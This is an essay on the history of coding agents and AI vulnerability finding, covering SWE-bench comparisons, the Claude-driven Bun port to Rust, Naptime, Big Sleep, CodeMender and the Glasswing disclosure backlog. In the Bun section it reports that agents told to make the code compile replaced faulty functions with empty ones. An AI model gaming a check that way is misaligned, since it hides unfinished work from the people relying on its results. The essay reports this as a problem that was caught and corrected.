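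SWE-agent used more tokens than Agentless and solved fewer tasks, so equal computation would not have helped it in this comparison. Unequal computation matters more for SWE-agent's win over the one-shot method. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of tasks in one shot and 18% with SWE-agent, at about 13 times the cost, so the one-shot method could have made about 13 attempts for the same money. If every attempt had a 2.67% chance on every task, at least one would succeed on 1 − (1 − 0.0267)^13, or about 30% of tasks. The true figure would probably be much lower, because some tasks are far harder than others. Someone would also have to pick out the right patch, a limitation that also applies to AutoCodeRover's three-run score.

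Passerine's scores depend on even more computation. A run on a sanitizer bug averaged 19.4 calls to the model, with about 180,000 characters of input each, or roughly 3.5 million characters per run and 70 million for all 20 runs. Rondon and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce this computation.

The second objection is that an agent starts with old tests, which may not work, and has to write its own test for the bug. Agentless faces the same problem. For 213 of the 300 tasks, the model wrote a test that seemed to reproduce the bug in the old code. When Xia and colleagues applied the developers' fix, only 94 of these tests showed that the bug was gone. The other 119 could have led the program to reject a correct patch. Some issues did not contain enough information for a complete test. To reduce the risk of rejecting correct patches, Agentless runs the existing tests first and ignores the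 new test if no patch passes it.

### From special tools to trained models

Sutton's lecture came just as the case for special interfaces was weakening. The notes list the Linux shell among the tools that models "can't use" yet. Later in 2025, Fried taught that recent models could do even better with just a shell. The example was mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, compared with thousands in SWE-agent. An online survey, *Coding Agents*, reports that mini-SWE-agent scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified. This shows that a strong model no longer needed special commands to do well, though the score can't be compared with SWE-agent's 12.47% because both the tasks and the models had changed.

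*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) also treats the agent-computer interface as a temporary solution, but for a different reason. It argues that developers should redesign software so that machines can use it directly. The success of mini-SWE-agent makes that redesign less urgent for programming, where models have learned to use tools made for people.

In a March 2026 lecture at Carnegie Mellon, *AI Coding Agents*, Zora Wang (2026) said that a fixed pipeline beat the open-source agents in 2024 because the models were too weak to use the tools for reading and editing files correctly. That fits AutoCodeRover's calls to commands that did not exist. It does not explain why, as Fried reported, OpenAI's much stronger o1 and o3 models briefly led SWE-bench Verified with Agentless. Fried said such reasoning models suit a fixed pipeline because they can take in a lot of context and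 write a complex answer in one go.

Wang's remedy was to train models on agent tasks instead of building better harnesses around them. This requires many repositories in which the code runs and tests can check the result. SWE-Gym used 200 hours of human work to prepare 2,400 such tasks. It had GPT-4o attempt them, kept the runs that passed the tests, and trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5, to imitate those runs.

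SWE-RL used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high reward. It didn't need to run code, because the reward depended on how closely the model's patch resembled the developers' patch. Chen and colleagues had found that text similarity is a poor way to score finished programs, but here it worked as a training signal. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters reached 41% on SWE-bench Verified, using a simplified version of Agentless. Researchers at Meta prepared 35,000 repositories with working tests for a later model, Code World Model, and gave the full reward only when the hidden tests passed. When they removed some of its tools or changed the harness, the model got worse but still did well, so it had learned more than how to use one set of commands.

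Fixed pipelines also remained useful for training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a simplified version of Agentless so that reinforcement learning can train the model to write patches without also training it to plan and use tools.

### The Bun port

By 2026, developers were combining dynamic and procedural control on much larger jobs. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude to translate 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had repeatedly crashed Bun.

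Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop with fixed roles. One Claude agent wrote or repaired code, at least two others reviewed the changes for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning. At times 64 agents worked at once. The loop set the order of the stages, and the agents decided how to carry out each one.

Sumner supervised the loops and had Claude change them when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing the same files ran version-control commands that interfered with one another's work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced faulty functions with empty ones. In response, Sumner gave the reviewers a stricter rule.

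Bun already had a test suite with a million checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it also worked on the Rust version, and the port did not depend on tests that the agents had written themselves. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and by 14 May the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, questioned how much this proved. He pointed out that the same tests had failed to catch the bugs in the old version, so they could not guarantee that a million new lines no person had reviewed were correct. Both writers had a stake. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, and Kelley had fallen out with the Bun project. Even so, Kelley admitted he had doubted that the technology could do the job, and accepted that Sumner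 had done it.

Willison found independent evidence that the new version was in use. On 19 July, an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust source files.

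## Finding and fixing security vulnerabilities, 2024 to 2026

Memory errors like those that crashed Bun can also be security vulnerabilities, because an attacker can sometimes use one to take control of a program. Sutton spent the rest of his lecture on finding vulnerabilities, starting with contests in which people break into software for practice.

### Capture-the-flag contests

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, the organisers hide a short secret text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program, file or server. An entrant solves the challenge by finding the flag, so software can check an answer by comparing it with the flag. This check is more exact than the unit tests in SWE-bench, which sometimes accept wrong code.

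*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) collected 200 challenges from New York University's annual contest. They include breaking weak encryption, recovering hidden data from files and exploiting flaws in compiled programs. The model could run Linux commands, create files, turn compiled code back into something like source code and check a flag, so the system was an agent by Sutton's definition. It had five attempts at each challenge. GPT-4 solved 10 challenges in total, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 solved eight each. Mixtral and LLaMA, two openly available models, solved none.

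Claude 3 scored 1,500 points in the 2022 final, more than the median human team's 1,321. A single challenge can be worth 500 points, so solving three difficult ones could be enough to reach 1,500. In 2023, Claude 3 scored no points in either round.

EnIGMA, another CTF agent from 2024, added security tools to SWE-agent's file and search commands. According to the attendee's notes, *Coding agents for vulnerability detection*, some of these tools were stateful, meaning they stayed open between turns. An ordinary command runs, prints its output and ends. A debugger pauses a running program so that its user can inspect the memory and use what they see to decide where to pause next. An agent limited to ordinary commands has to write the whole debugging session before it has seen any of the values. Server connections raise the same problem, since a server may send a new message and wait for the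 right reply.

The notes give EnIGMA's result on the NYU benchmark as "3 to 13 %", which probably means that the share of solved challenges rose from 3% to 13%. Better tools are a likelier cause of the rise than the use of agents, the explanation given in the notes, because the system that Shao and colleagues built already had tools and many turns. However, EnIGMA's prompt also included advice drawn from failed runs, and the notes do not separate the effect of this advice from that of the tools.

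### Why real code is harder

A CTF challenge always contains a weakness, but Sutton called detection in real code a needle-in-a-haystack problem. Suppose a project has 50,000 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable, and a detector catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the safe ones. The detector produces about 500 false alarms, so only one warning in 51 is real.

Sutton also asked how much of a program the model needs to see. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Open WebUI, an interface for chatting with language models. User text passed through several components before one inserted it unsafely into a web page. A model that saw only one of those components could easily miss the problem.

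Tangled commits mix a security fix with other changes. If researchers building training data label every function changed in such a commit as vulnerable, they mislabel the ones in which the developer only renamed a variable.

The older methods in the lecture each have limitations. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs, and many fuzzers keep altering the inputs that reach new parts of the code. Every crash comes with an input that reproduces it. But a fuzzer can't find flaws in parts of the program that its setup leaves out, and it may never generate a rare combination of values. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover parts that no test reaches. According to the notes, its weakness is a high rate of false positives, because it often can't determine which paths through the code could really occur.

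Models fine-tuned to label single functions as safe or vulnerable get only that function as input, without the rest of the program. Their training data is also poor. Ji and colleagues point to wrong labels and duplicates in BigVul and Devign, two widely used datasets. The models' scores can mislead too. F1, a standard score, combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of flaws found. If half the functions in a test are vulnerable, a model that has learned nothing can score 0.67 by labeling every function vulnerable. JITVul, a 2025 benchmark, therefore tests models on pairs of functions from before and after a fix.

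### Naptime and the value of a crash

Google's Project Zero began building Naptime in mid-2023, with tools modelled on how its own researchers work. Glazunov and Brand (2024) describe four of them. The code browser shows a function's source code and finds references to it. The Python tool runs scripts, so the model can calculate a long or complicated input instead of writing it token by token. The debugger runs the target program on an input, pauses it at chosen points and shows the values there. The model uses the reporter to give up or report success, and if it reports success, separate software checks whether the program crashed.

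Naptime builds the target with AddressSanitizer, which crashes the program when it detects a memory error. Without a sanitizer, a program can misuse memory and keep running. A sanitizer crash is a precise verifier because the error has actually occurred, on a known input that anyone can run again. The absence of a crash doesn't prove that the program is safe, because many flaws never cause one, including two of Sutton's examples: SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command, and improper authentication.

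Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta. In each task, the model receives the source code of a small program and must find an input that triggers the program's flaw. In Meta's version, the model had to reply with only the input, without writing out any reasoning. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores, where 1 is the maximum. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into an area of memory than fits there. The single answers on memory corruption also benefited from the sanitizer.

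| Test | One answer | Best of 20 answers | One Naptime run | Best of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, easy solution removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, Meta's paper had reported 0.05, and Naptime reached 1.00 with only ten runs. Extra computation explains little of this. A run has at most 16 steps, so 20 single answers take at least as many calls to the model as one run, and they scored 0.20 against 0.71. (The later steps of a run cost more, as they did for SWE-agent.)

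Naptime compared less well on memory corruption, where 20 single answers scored slightly better than one Naptime run. The sanitizer alone had doubled the score of a single answer, from 0.16 to 0.32. The tools helped mainly when the model had many runs. Scores for single answers levelled off by about 20 attempts, while the two Gemini models that Glazunov and Brand tested further were still improving at 40 runs.

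Part of the 0.76 score came from a mistake in the benchmark. Some of the programs contained a check that stopped them when they read an unexpected character, so a model could cause a crash without finding the intended flaw. With that check removed, the score fell to 0.55. The verifier had correctly detected a crash in each case, but it could not determine whether the intended flaw had caused it.

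The wording of the task also affected scores. Meta's prompt for the buffer overflow tests did not mention a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 runs rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They also warned that these small programs always contain a bug that is easy to find, while much of real security research is finding the right place to look.

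### Big Sleep and the SQLite bug

Naptime became Big Sleep when researchers from Google DeepMind, including Sutton, joined the project. The team used variant analysis to decide where to look, starting from a bug that developers had fixed and searching for similar ones they had missed. Google Project Zero had noticed that attackers kept exploiting such variants and that fuzzing was not catching them.

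The team ran its first large trial on SQLite, a widely used database engine. It collected recent commits, removed trivial ones, gave the agent each remaining commit's message and changes, and had it search the current code for related problems. The notes describe the starting point as a recently fixed bug, but in the successful run it was a large change to how SQLite handles certain queries, and the flaw the agent found was only loosely related to that change.

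The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested that the changed code might mishandle conditions in a query. After it worked around the missing module that had made its first test fail, its explanation was still vague, and the program crashed because of a slightly different bug from the one it was testing for. Its explanation then became much more exact. SQLite uses −1 as a special value where a column number normally goes, and one function did not handle that value. The model wrote a short input for that case, and the program crashed again.

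An assertion, a debugging check in SQLite's code, caused the crash. Release builds leave such checks out, and Google's researchers found that without this one the function would write outside its own area of memory, which an attacker could probably exploit. The automatic check established that the bug was real, but people had to work out how serious it was. The researchers reported it in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release.

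The team then tried to find the bug with AFL, a well-known fuzzer, after confirming that its starting inputs contained the relevant keywords. AFL ran for 150 CPU-hours, or about six days on one processor core, without finding the bug. This test replaced the whole system with another, so it was not an ablation, which removes one part of a system, although it is called a "good ablation" in the notes. The comparison also favored the agent, since AFL is poorly suited to SQL because most of the inputs it generates are not valid queries. Google published neither the agent's computing cost nor the number of runs that failed, so the test cannot show which method was cheaper.

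Gaps in the existing fuzzing setups explain why nobody had found the bug earlier. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, tested SQLite without the extension that contained the flaw. Another setup used an older version of the function, which did not have the bug. A third could have reached the bug, but few people seem to have used that setup. The Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as the agent. The case shows that an agent can find a real flaw that had gone unnoticed in a well-tested project, but not whether agents were better than good fuzzing in 2024.

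### Searching whole repositories

A year later, Popa and Flynn (2025) wrote in *Introducing CodeMender* that Google projects such as Big Sleep and OSS-Fuzz had shown that AI could find unknown flaws in well-tested software. They did not say how many flaws the projects had found or how many attempts had failed. Benchmarks do count failures, and by 2026 some covered whole repositories.

VulnGym contains 184 published security advisories from 23 popular projects. To limit leakage, Ji and colleagues used only advisories from November 2025 onwards. An agent receives an advisory's title and description, along with the vulnerable code. It must find where an attacker's input enters the program, where the damage happens, and the path between them. Both ends of the path must be within five lines of the reference answer.

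On the 31 advisories with the longest paths, the best of nine combinations of model and harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands, succeeded on seven (22.58%). The same model in Claude Code succeeded on three. In over a quarter of the failures, the agent did not find the right file for either end of the path. Even when the researchers supplied both ends, the agents' accounts of the path between them had little in common with the reference.

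These agents already knew from the advisory what kind of flaw to look for, so finding an unknown one should be harder. In other ways the test understates what agents can do. The tested agents could read files but not run the program, so they couldn't use the debugger or the crash check that Big Sleep relied on. Ji and colleagues also didn't test any GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

Results on CyberGym, which does use crashes, are very different from those on VulnGym. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) lists CyberGym as having 1,507 tasks in C and C++. In each task, the agent receives a description of the flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program. Scoring also uses the patched code, which helps to exclude unrelated crashes like those in CyberSecEval 2. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the best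 scores rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Stronger models probably explain part of the gap between the two benchmarks, as does the chance to test a guess by running the program, which no agent had in VulnGym.

### CodeMender and the problem of a correct fix

CodeMender is a Google agent that repairs vulnerabilities, and Sutton is one of 13 people credited in its announcement. Popa and Flynn reported in October 2025 that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes in six months, including some in projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code. They did not report how many fixes the projects had rejected.

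A crash shows that a bug exists, but the crash going away is much weaker evidence that a patch has fixed the bug. In one of CodeMender's cases, the crash report pointed to a write beyond the end of a memory area, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. Patching the code where it crashed might have stopped the crash without correcting that mistake. CodeMender therefore combines a debugger with static analysis, fuzzing and tests that compare the program's behaviour before and after the change. A second model checks for unintended effects. When CodeMender was announced, human researchers still reviewed every patch before sending it to a project.

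The agent can also make code safer before anyone finds a particular flaw. In libwebp, an image compression library, it added annotations that make the compiler insert checks that memory accesses stay within bounds. In 2023, attackers used a buffer overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones. Popa and Flynn wrote that the annotations would have made that flaw impossible to exploit, along with most other buffer overflows in the annotated parts of the library.

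### The repair backlog

By 2026, agents were finding flaws much faster than people could deal with them. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searches open-source software and publishes a ledger of what it finds.

In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), Poireault wrote that the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed by 2 November and that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the affected projects' maintainers. The counts came from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compared the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and called the result a "staggering failure".

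That comparison is unfair, because most of the 37,966 are candidates that no person has reviewed, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. The number of fixes is also uncertain. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes beside the ledger lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Maintainers have patched 12% of the reported flaws by the dashboard's count and about 4% by the ledger's.

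By May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) quoted that month in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The share patched had doubled by November, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Some of those reports are wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review. In many cases the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of these reports by early November. It judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity. One project is a small sample, but each false report took its maintainers' time.

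All three parties to this argument have something to sell or promote. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and Anthropic sells the models that find them. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it, and he writes that developers have fixed the vulnerabilities in 80% of its 120 reports. If that figure is right, careful checking may help maintainers more than a larger number of findings would, though the project has not had to handle thousands.

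The Big Sleep team had hoped that AI would give defenders a lasting advantage, because attackers can't use a flaw that developers fix before release. That happened with SQLite, in a case that involved a single report about new code and developers who responded within a day. Anthropic's reports mostly concern software that people already use, so attackers can exploit a flaw until users install the fix, and users may not have installed a patch listed on the dashboard. There is little sign so far that attackers are benefiting. VulnCheck found that they had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic, though that count excludes unpublished flaws.

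The danger grows if attackers can find the same flaws with their own models. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck was wrong to take them as a sign that other people were already using models to find the same flaws. But Anthropic has seen rediscovery by others increase as models improve, and its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as a reason for cutting the time maintainers have before Anthropic makes a flaw public. From January 2027, they will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90.

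A shorter disclosure deadline reduces the time that users are unaware of a flaw attackers might already know about. But if the maintainers miss the deadline, every attacker can learn about the unfixed flaw from the published report. Anthropic tries to include a patch or a workaround with each report, and allows more time for software that is hard to update. It has given maintainers a final 30 days for serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago and has not yet made public.
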